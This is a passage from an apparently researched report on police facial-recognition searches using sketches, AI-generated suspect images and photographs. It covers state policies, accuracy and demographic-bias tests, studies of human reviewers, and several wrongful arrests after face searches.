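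Police can check the result more reliably than they can with most sketches, by comparing a candidate's DNA with the sample from the crime scene. This could quickly clear an innocent person, but that person would still have come under suspicion, and perhaps had to give a DNA sample, because of a guess about someone else's face.

### AI-generated pictures of suspects

Widely available image generators made photorealistic police sketches easy to produce. *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* (Xiang, 2023) describes a program that two developers built with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 at a hackathon in December 2022. They wanted to shorten the two to three hours that a drawing usually takes. The program had no users at the time.

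In 2025, police in Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, published AI-generated pictures of suspects in two cases, an attempted kidnapping in April and a shooting in November. The department confirmed to Phoenix New Times that these were the only two. According to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*, the department used ChatGPT, and neither picture had led to an arrest by December.

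The department's artist, Mike Bonasera, first draws the face by hand from the witness's description, according to Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* (2025). He then uses the software to turn the drawing into a realistic face. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*, he describes asking for changes, such as an older face or a wider chin, until the witness says "that's the guy". The changes take minutes instead of hours.

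Bonasera justifies the new method by saying that the public ignores pencil drawings (Wilkins, *Police Admit They’re Using ChatGPT to Generate “Sketches” of Suspects*). A realistic picture may well attract more attention, but that helps only if it looks like the offender. If the software has invented the skin texture or the shape of the nose, more people may report the wrong man. A pencil drawing at least makes it obvious that the likeness is approximate.

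The Goodyear police labeled the November picture with a notice that the image came from statements by victims or witnesses and "does not depict a real person", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). The notice could disappear if someone crops the picture or shares it without the caption.

The news reports describe both pictures as appeals for tips from the public, not as probes for a face search. But an officer could easily use one as a probe, and face-recognition software would process it like any other photograph, including the details the image generator made up.

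Police also use AI to alter real photographs. In September 2026, Sheriff Drew Robinson of Martin County, North Carolina, announced that his office would stop using AI to enhance pictures of suspects. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos* (Weston, 2026) reports that the office had withdrawn an altered image from a public appeal to identify people after a break-in at a speedway. Enhancement can do the same damage as pasting in features by hand, because the software may replace a blurred nose with a sharp one that belongs to nobody involved.

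### Current rules on search images

Some American states and departments now forbid sketch searches. An early ban, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.080* (2020), bars police from using face recognition to identify someone from "a sketch or other manually produced image". The Maryland General Assembly included a similar ban in a 2024 bill, which took effect that October, according to Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Maryland State Police's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024), which other agencies in the state can adapt, also contains the ban. In 2019, Georgetown had listed a Maryland agency among those that seemed to accept sketches.

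These bans may not cover AI-generated faces. A department could argue that a face made by ChatGPT is not "manually produced", even if the process began with a pencil drawing. But Washington's law also forbids substantially manipulating an image in ways inconsistent with the software's intended use, which might cover such a picture.

The police in Bristol, Virginia, have a clearer policy, which took effect in June 2025. It bars searches using artists' sketches, AI-generated faces and manipulated pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. It makes a narrow exception for cases such as photographs of missing people altered to make them look older.

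Other departments have rules that do not mention sketches:

- In Arvada Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), a Colorado police policy, the examples of probes include camera stills, social media pictures and "facial images provided by a victim or witness". The last item probably means photographs, but an officer could read it to include a sketch. The policy also forbids substantial manipulation that is inconsistent with the software's intended use.
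- The NYPD allows only cropping, rotation and changes in brightness, and states that it never alters a probe in a way that affects facial features. This would rule out pasted eyes and lips. The rules describe probes as photographs or video images and leave unforeseen uses to three senior officials.

Officers do not always follow written rules. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes a case in which a fire marshal helped an NYPD detective obtain a search outside the department's photo collection. Judge Valentina Morales ruled in 2025 that this clearly violated NYPD policy.

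At least one British police force was using composites in face searches by March 2026. Journalists at Liberty Investigates discovered the practice, and the civil-liberties group Liberty (2026) called it reckless but did not name the force. In a later summary, *Facial Recognition*, Liberty refers to "some" forces and complains that each can choose how to use the technology. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports a total of more than 25,000 searches of recorded images a month, usually with pictures from cameras, phones and social media, but gives no number for composites.

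### Permission, attempts and results

The public record contains more evidence of permission than of attempts, and very little about results:

| Agency | Were sketches permitted? | Is an attempt known? | What is known about the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Yes | No | Nothing published |
| Washington County, Oregon | Yes | Yes, at least one test | It pointed to an existing suspect |
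| Pinellas County, Florida | Yes | Unclear | The office considered success doubtful |
| NYPD | Unclear | Yes | A detective said sketches did not work |
| At least one British force | Apparently | Yes | Nothing published |

No police agency is known to have published a hit rate for sketch searches, and no publicly documented arrest clearly followed from such a search. Police did make an arrest after acting on the Harrelson search, which used a substitute for the suspect's face, but that substitute was a photograph rather than a sketch.

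Such arrests may have happened without becoming public. Washington County deputies did not have to mention face searches in their arrest reports. The Post's records request produced only nine case reports that mentioned a face search, although deputies had run more than 1,000 searches in a single year. Public defenders told the Georgetown researchers that they did not usually receive information about face searches. However, police and vendors have good reason to publicise a success, so the lack of a clear example is weak evidence that successes are rare.

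Between October 2011 and April 2017, the NYPD recorded 3,817 possible matches from face searches, which led to 2,878 arrests. It counted five people as misidentified, but that number includes only the mistakes it discovered. The figures do not separate sketches, edited pictures and ordinary photographs. They also appear to leave out searches that produced no possible match, so dividing the arrests by 3,817 would not give a hit rate.

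Newer reporting rules may reveal little about searches that use sketches. Bristol has to report its match rates to the state, but its figures will not cover suspect sketches because the department bans them. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit police have run fewer searches since a 2024 legal settlement. It breaks down recent searches by crime but not by type of image.

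Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement* quotes Clare Garvie of the Georgetown center, who wrote in 2022 that police had used face searches for over 20 years without asking how reliable the results were. To count both the misses and the successes of sketch searches, a police force could start by recording every search, including those that returned nothing useful, and whether other evidence later confirmed or cleared each candidate. When it identified an offender by another route, it could check whether that person's mugshot had been in the gallery and where the sketch search had ranked it.

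## Tests of photo searches: accuracy, demographic differences and human review

Controlled tests of police face searches nearly always use photographs. They indicate the best result a sketch search could achieve, and they show which errors remain even when the search image is a clear photograph.

### Good photographs and poor ones

NIST's 2021 results showed that leading algorithms very rarely miss a match between two mugshots, even among 12 million people. Developers have since submitted newer versions. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm the British Home Office has chosen for a new national service, announced in August that it had come first in every type of mugshot search in NIST's latest round. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots* reports that it was in the top ten in an earlier round. Rankings don't measure how much the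 algorithms' error rates differ. If the top ten all miss about one search in 1,000, police gain little by choosing the first over the tenth.

The software that searches the UK Police National Database, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, also did almost perfectly when the National Physical Laboratory tested it without a threshold. But the test used very good pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The photographer replaced any phone or camera picture that was blurred or showed the person with closed eyes. Every picture showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. In a still from a shop camera, the whole face may span fewer pixels than that, and police can't retake the picture.

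The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never picked one twin when searching for the other, but comparisons between them scored as high as two photographs of one person usually do. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive figures. If only one twin had been in the gallery, a search for the other might well have returned the wrong person with a high score. A high score cannot rule out a close lookalike, even when the photograph is excellent.

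Operational figures are much harder to interpret. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) counted 3,813 images that Police Scotland searched against the national database in 2023–24. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reports that only 2% of the force's searches found a potential match, and describes inadequate custody photographs as a problem. Yet CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article about a police inspection, reports that 74% of 291,341 searches by UK police in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match.

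Poor photographs are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Scottish figure may count matches a reviewer accepted, while the UK figure may count any face the software returned. Neither figure measures how many matches were correct. A low rate could result from poor images, offenders who had never been arrested or a high threshold.

### Demographic differences in NIST's tests

A 2019 NIST study found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often varied by a factor below three. With good photographs from official applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans.

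NIST found that many American algorithms had much higher false positive rates for Asian faces than for white faces, but that some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such dramatic difference. The faces in the training data may be one reason, though the study did not test causes.

*FRTE Demographics*, a table that NIST updates as developers submit algorithms, attributes false positives mainly to real similarity between faces. This similarity occurs even in pristine images, so better cameras would not solve the problem. To measure false positives, NIST compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Random pairs would be too easy to tell apart, because many would combine a young man with an old woman. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three comparisons in 100,000 give a false match overall, then compares the rate between groups.

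Error rates can still differ greatly between demographic groups. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that with the top-performing system in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio between two such narrow groups will be much larger than one between all women and all men.

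Industry groups and some analysts think critics have exaggerated demographic differences in accuracy. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says the differences were "undetectable" for the most accurate products. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, examined the 17 most accurate algorithms for comparing pairs of photographs. When the false positive rate for white men was set at 0.01%, more than half had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women.

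Those rates are low enough for checking one traveller against one passport, but a search of 180,000 photographs would produce about 18 false matches at 0.01% and about 54 at 0.03%. ITIF's comparison also leaves out Black women, who had the highest false positive rate in the British test of the police database software.

### The British tests

The laboratory's gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 photographs from each of six groups. The table shows how often, at each of four thresholds, a search for a volunteer who was not in the gallery returned a stranger's photograph.

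| Person searched for | Volunteers | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 53 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 82 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a ratio that British newspapers repeated. The ratio is imprecise because, with about ten searches per volunteer, the 0.1% rate for white women probably reflects a single false positive, and a second one would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 15%. But the difference between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

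Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the ratio between the rates for Black and white women from about 100 to 5, but increases the difference from about 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold returns strangers in far more searches for every group, yet someone who quotes only the ratio could argue that it is fairer.

At 0.90 the software produced no false positives for any group, but it found some groups more often than others when they were in the gallery. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%, although they had few false positives at 0.80.

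The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The software is apparently worse at telling young faces apart, perhaps because they have fewer lines and marks.

Police have not said which threshold they use. The Home Office reports in its summary of the test that, at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. The laboratory measured a rate of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. The police setting was therefore probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives become large.

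Other software did better on the same volunteers. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science and Technology in Policing, 2023) reported no demographic variation in retrospective searches with NEC's NeoFace, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the Idemia algorithm made no errors of either kind for any group. Outside that range, some demographic differences appeared. At a stricter threshold that missed 5% of people overall, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

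Large demographic differences are therefore avoidable in face recognition. The test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.08%, even if the searches were independent. The national database has about 19 million photographs, over 100 times as many as the test gallery, and at that size a rate of 0.08% could grow to about 8%. Poor camera images could also shift scores out of the range in which the test had no errors.

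### How the gallery and the searches change the differences

A false positive in a database search may harm the stranger whose photograph comes up. The laboratory therefore also calculated the demographic mix of these strangers if police searched for people resembling those arrested in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of arrests among the six groups, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list. White men are 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the wrong people. With no threshold, Black women would be 4% and white men 47%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

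That calculation changed the searches but kept the gallery balanced, and real galleries are not balanced. Suppose that a comparison between two Black women gives a false match once in a million times, that a comparison between two white men gives one once in 10 million times, and that false matches occur only within the same group. With 30,000 photographs from each group, the false positive rate would be 3% in searches for Black women and 0.3% in searches for white men.

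If a gallery of 19 million photographs had the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men. The false positive rate per search would then be about 17% for Black women and 73% for white men, even though any one comparison is ten times more likely to produce a false positive for Black women. A claim that software is fair or unfair means little unless it specifies the gallery and whether the rate is per comparison or per search.

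### How police and the vendor replied

Cognitec says in its defence that the Home Office was using old software. Version 5.5 came out in 2020 and the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The newer version may well be fairer, but that does not help people whose photographs police searched with the old one.

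Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The results came out in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only the week before it responded. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

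The Home Office says it has bought the Idemia algorithm as a replacement, and that police have reissued their training and guidance. In its summary of the Idemia test, it promises to choose the settings using the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the results. Until the replacement is in use, the main protection is human review. A trained operator checks the candidates, then an investigating officer checks the operator's choice. The Home Office says these steps reduce the risk to innocent people, but the laboratory did not test the human reviewers. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

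### How well people review candidates

Psychologists have tested reviewers separately and found that people are bad at matching photographs of strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to pick out the person shown in a new photograph or decide that nobody on the list matched. They made errors on more than half of the lists of adults and more than 60% of the lists of children.

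Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. This may be because officers seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many errors.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compared more kinds of reviewer. Each person rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a scale from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they showed different people. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

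| Reviewers | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, with less training | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |

The best of the study's four algorithms dated from 2017 and scored 0.96, slightly above the typical examiner. Individual scores varied widely within every group, so a job title doesn't reliably indicate skill. A police force could learn more about its reviewers' skill by testing them on pairs of photos with known answers than by checking that they had attended a course.

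Averaging several examiners' ratings improved accuracy, and combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners' ratings. This supports using two reviewers, provided they work independently. An officer's review isn't independent if the officer knows that a trained operator has already confirmed the match.

Reviewer errors can undo much of what an accurate search achieves. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, 300 of them for people in the gallery, and the software lists the right person in all 300. If reviewers pick out that person half the time, they find 150 suspects. If they also choose a stranger in a fifth of the 700 searches for people who are not in the gallery, they produce 140 wrong leads, and nearly half of all the leads are wrong.

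### Whether the software's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers usually know what the software concluded before they look at the faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed volunteers pairs of faces already labelled on screen as the same person or different people. Most labels were correct, but in all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

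In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers rated the similarity of two faces after seeing an earlier decision about whether they showed the same person. They told matching from non-matching pairs as well as people who saw no decision, so they had not stopped paying attention. But the label "same person" made them more willing to call any pair a match. The effect was the same whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a person.

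These volunteers judged pairs, whereas a police reviewer looks through a ranked list in which every face resembles the probe. A face's position on the list may have a similar effect to the labels, because the first face is presented as the best match. Hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates would remove that influence, but it would also hide useful information, such as how weak a match is. It would be better for reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the scores.

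British inspectors found that investigators sometimes trusted search results too much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some did not know a result was intelligence rather than evidence. Some did too little checking before acting on a possible match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

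The inspection's findings weaken the Home Office's argument, made less than a year earlier, that training and review protect people from the software's bias. If reviewers accept the software's suggestions too readily, a group that appears more often among the wrong candidates will also appear more often among the wrong leads. However, an inspection cannot measure an error rate as an experiment can. The police chiefs' lead on facial recognition replied that forces remained committed to responsible use.

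### Demographic differences in sketch searches

The demographic tests by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory used photographs, and the sketch scores quoted so far are averages over everyone in a test. Neither gives false positive rates for sketches by race, sex or age.

Some of the bias in photo searches probably carries over to sketch searches. If a network places the faces of Black women close together, a sketch placed among them will be close to many strangers' faces, just as a photograph would be. But the size of the effect could be different. A pencil sketch may contain little information about skin tone, so the wrong candidates may come from several groups. Fine-tuning on sketches also changes the network, so a threshold that worked equally well for all groups with photographs may no longer do so.

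Sketches also add a source of bias that photographs do not have, the other-race effect. A witness or artist may produce a poorer likeness of someone of another race, as may have happened with the composites in PRIP-VSGC. Even software that is fair with photographs could find fewer offenders from one group and return more strangers, depending on who described and drew the offenders.

Without a threshold, the false positive rate is 100% for every group, so comparing the rates can't reveal demographic differences. A useful test would count how many of the strangers on the list belong to each group, as the laboratory did for photographs, and how often reviewers choose them.

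Such a test would need far more sketches than researchers have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 sketches from each group. They would also need witnesses and artists of several races, each describing or drawing faces of several races, to separate errors in the drawing from errors in the matching.

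## Wrongful arrests after face searches

Police in the United States have arrested people whom reviewers wrongly picked from face search results, and court papers and news investigations describe how these arrests happened. None of the known cases is reported to have begun with a sketch, but police could make most of the same mistakes after a sketch search.

### An early case in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from an expensive shop. A camera had filmed the thief, and Michigan's state face-recognition software returned hundreds of possible matches. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a trained state examiner chose Williams. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", along with his lips and cheeks. A close lookalike can share all of these features, so comparing them in detail did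 not stop her from choosing the wrong man.

Detroit police also used a photo line-up. They held Williams for about 30 hours, and the case against him was later dismissed. Detroit paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. Michigan State Police declined to discuss the error but said the state relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. The investigators had relied partly on the examiner, and nobody had independently connected Williams to the theft.

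### A masked face and a steered witness

In late 2020, a camera on a parked bus filmed two men beating a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis, Missouri. Months later, a detective used face recognition software to compare a still of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, with more than 250,000 local mugshots. The software returned several possible matches, and the detective pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene.

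The guard had a brain injury from the attack and said he remembered very little, but officers still showed him six photographs. The Washington Post reports that he first put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept that choice, and he brought Gatlin's picture back. A detective asked him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and he then picked Gatlin. His statement was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint.

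Gatlin could not prove where he had been eight months earlier, so his public defender challenged the identification. A judge watched body-camera video of the line-up in February 2024 and immediately barred the identification from court. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective testified that he did not believe the way Gatlin was identified was reliable. St. Louis County police said they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review such cases.

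The Post reports that Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, some of it after he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* says 17 months, and ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) says about two years. Gatlin sued the agencies and officers in January 2025. He has since added a product-liability claim against Amazon Web Services over Rekognition, the software that Washington County tested with a sketch. Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using it for criminal investigations.

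### A photograph from a fake ID

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. The search returned a picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

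According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched with surveillance pictures of the woman herself. WDAY News obtained the police file and reported, in a story reposted online by rainwall, that the detective then looked at Lipps's social media. West Fargo police had the same match but said they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

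US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but the detective did not learn that she was in custody there until 5 December, according to the police timeline in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Her lawyer agreed to an interview two weeks later. She left jail on 24 December, after 163 days. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

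Fargo's police chief admitted errors in March 2026 and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The dismissal allows prosecutors to bring the charges again, and the chief's interim successor has said they may. He also said in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that the first investigation "could have been more complete". Clearview AI said its software generates leads and does not make identifications. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Fargo has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

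A forger can put anyone's picture on an identity card. If the picture showed a stranger, even a perfect search would have led police to that stranger rather than to the woman at the bank. The NYPD's search with Woody Harrelson's photograph had the same weakness, but those detectives knew the face was not the suspect's.

A correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 check. Face recognition software had correctly identified him in the bank's video, but the bank had given police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 check.

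### Three arrests linked to Jacksonville

The Florida lawsuit filed in June 2026 and the later reports about Jacksonville overlap. They concern at least three men, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was involved in all three cases.

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, brought the lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side, and some of its allegations are based on belief rather than documents. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance video on a computer screen with his phone. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

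A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the search, apparently with those photographs. According to the lead officer's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". Such a score measures similarity, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates there were or pass on their scores.

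It is unclear which photo database was searched. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) names the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. The amended complaint does not specify the database and no longer lists that sheriff as a defendant.

The lead officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A restaurant manager had told the officer that the suspect was a regular customer. When another officer showed her six photographs two months after the incident, she chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

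Licence-plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident or the days on either side, though he could have travelled in another car. It was also very unlikely that a regular customer would live 300 miles away, as Dillon did. The ACLU alleges that the officer left the plate search, the phone call and the "regular customer" description out of the warrant application.

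Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to issue a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered him a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The lawsuit seeks damages and policy changes.

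The sheriff's office handled Jalil Richardson's case itself. A man had bought a stolen car from a stranger in a Jacksonville car park in April 2025. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, a deputy ran a face search using surveillance video and a fake Georgia ID and got an "85 percent" match to Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina. AfroTech reports that the buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up. The published accounts do not identify which gallery of photos the deputy searched.

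Time cards showed that Richardson was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He still spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, according to *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026). Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Investigators later determined that he had not committed the theft, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

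The third man is a 38-year-old father whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him temporarily from his daughter. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating search results as probable cause instead of leads to investigate.

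### Why a line-up can repeat the software's error

Police in several of these cases thought that a witness had confirmed the match. The ACLU argues that the witness was only repeating it:

1. The software picks someone who resembles the suspect from a very large gallery.
2. Police add photographs of "fillers", people they know to be innocent, who resemble the candidate rather than the suspect.
3. The witness looks for the face closest to the one they remember, and that is usually the candidate's.

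Gary Wells, the psychologist who led the 2005 experiments on composites and memory, told The Washington Post that many people may be unable to tell a lookalike from the offender, so of course they will pick the lookalike.

The value of a witness's choice depends on how often the witness would choose an innocent candidate:

chance that the chosen person is guilty = pg / [pg + (1 − p)i]

Here p is the chance of guilt before the line-up, g is the chance that the witness picks a guilty candidate, and i is the chance that the witness picks an innocent one. Suppose p is 20% and g is 60%. For i, the first two rows of the table use the rates at which students picked an innocent man in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, with the smallest and the largest gallery. The last row assumes an even closer lookalike.

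| Chance of picking an innocent candidate | Chance of guilt after the witness picks the candidate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 65% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 40% | 27% |

In the last row, the witness's choice raises the chance of guilt only from 20% to 27%. An officer who treats that choice as independent confirmation will greatly overestimate the strength of the case. The witness's confidence may not be a useful guide either. Dillon's line-up witness was completely sure, and she thought she was recognising a regular customer.

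A line-up can still help if the witness rejects the candidate. Lipps's lawyer, Eric Rice, told A&E Crime + Investigation that Fargo police should have shown witnesses her photograph alongside other people's. That might have cleared her, because West Fargo had searched for the face on a card, not the face of the woman the bank staff saw. But if the woman had chosen a card with a picture that resembled her own face, witnesses might have picked Lipps too.

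An officer who compares the two faces is no more independent than the witness. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a camera image of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. Detectives in three Maryland counties thought she looked like the suspect and obtained warrants, although she lived in Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. Detectives in two of the counties had heard only that someone had "recognized" her, so they may not have known that the lead came from software.

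Written policies often do not specify what corroboration a face search result needs. Jacksonville Beach told officers not to act solely on a search result but to make their "own identity determination". The ACLU points out that the policy did not define adequate corroboration, so an officer could reasonably think a line-up was enough.

### How many cases are known

The ACLU keeps the most widely quoted count of wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face-search results. The count was 14 people in spring 2026 and rose to 15 in June, when the ACLU added Richardson. Witnesses wrongly picked the software's candidate from photo line-ups in more than half of the 15 cases.

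The true number is at least 17, because the 15 do not include Nick or Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky can go ahead after a November ruling reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Vernau would be an 18th, but the ACLU does not list him, presumably because the software identified him correctly. The Washington Post did include him in its January 2025 count of eight people.

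Part of the increase since then comes from old cases. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. The rise from eight to 17 therefore does not show that wrongful arrests doubled in two years.

### What case reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because neither the number of wrongful arrests nor the number of face searches is known. For a hypothetical 100,000 arrests after face searches, the rate of wrongful arrest would be about one in 5,900 if the 17 known cases were the only mistakes, and about one in 120 if only one mistake in 50 had become public. The public record does not rule out either rate.

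Many mistakes could stay hidden because defendants who never learn of a face search cannot challenge it, and some innocent people may plead guilty. According to the Post, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure of these searches. Other cases remain disputed. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 after a search that used a poor photograph and returned a low confidence score. He maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information about the system to challenge it. The ACLU mentions his case but does not include it among its 15 cases.

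The known wrongful arrests are probably not typical of those that never came to light. At least five of the 15 people lived in a different city or state from the crime, which made it easier to show that police had the wrong person. Someone who lived nearby and was alone at the time would find that much harder. Gatlin had no alibi, and the case against him collapsed largely because an officer had recorded the line-up.

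The Post also looked for weak investigations rather than proven mistakes. It found 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to judge. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This is good evidence that the practice extended beyond a few careless officers, but the 23 may not be typical of American police. Not everyone arrested this way was innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, one of four such people pleaded guilty to theft.

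Case reports also can't show whether face searches cause more wrongful arrests than they prevent. Witnesses made mistakes long before police had the software, and the National Registry of Exonerations has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness identification, more than a quarter of its total. A face search might prevent some of these mistakes by leading police to the offender before a witness picks an innocent person. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar investigations with and without face searches, counting the offenders found and the innocent people arrested in each group.

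### What would happen after a sketch search

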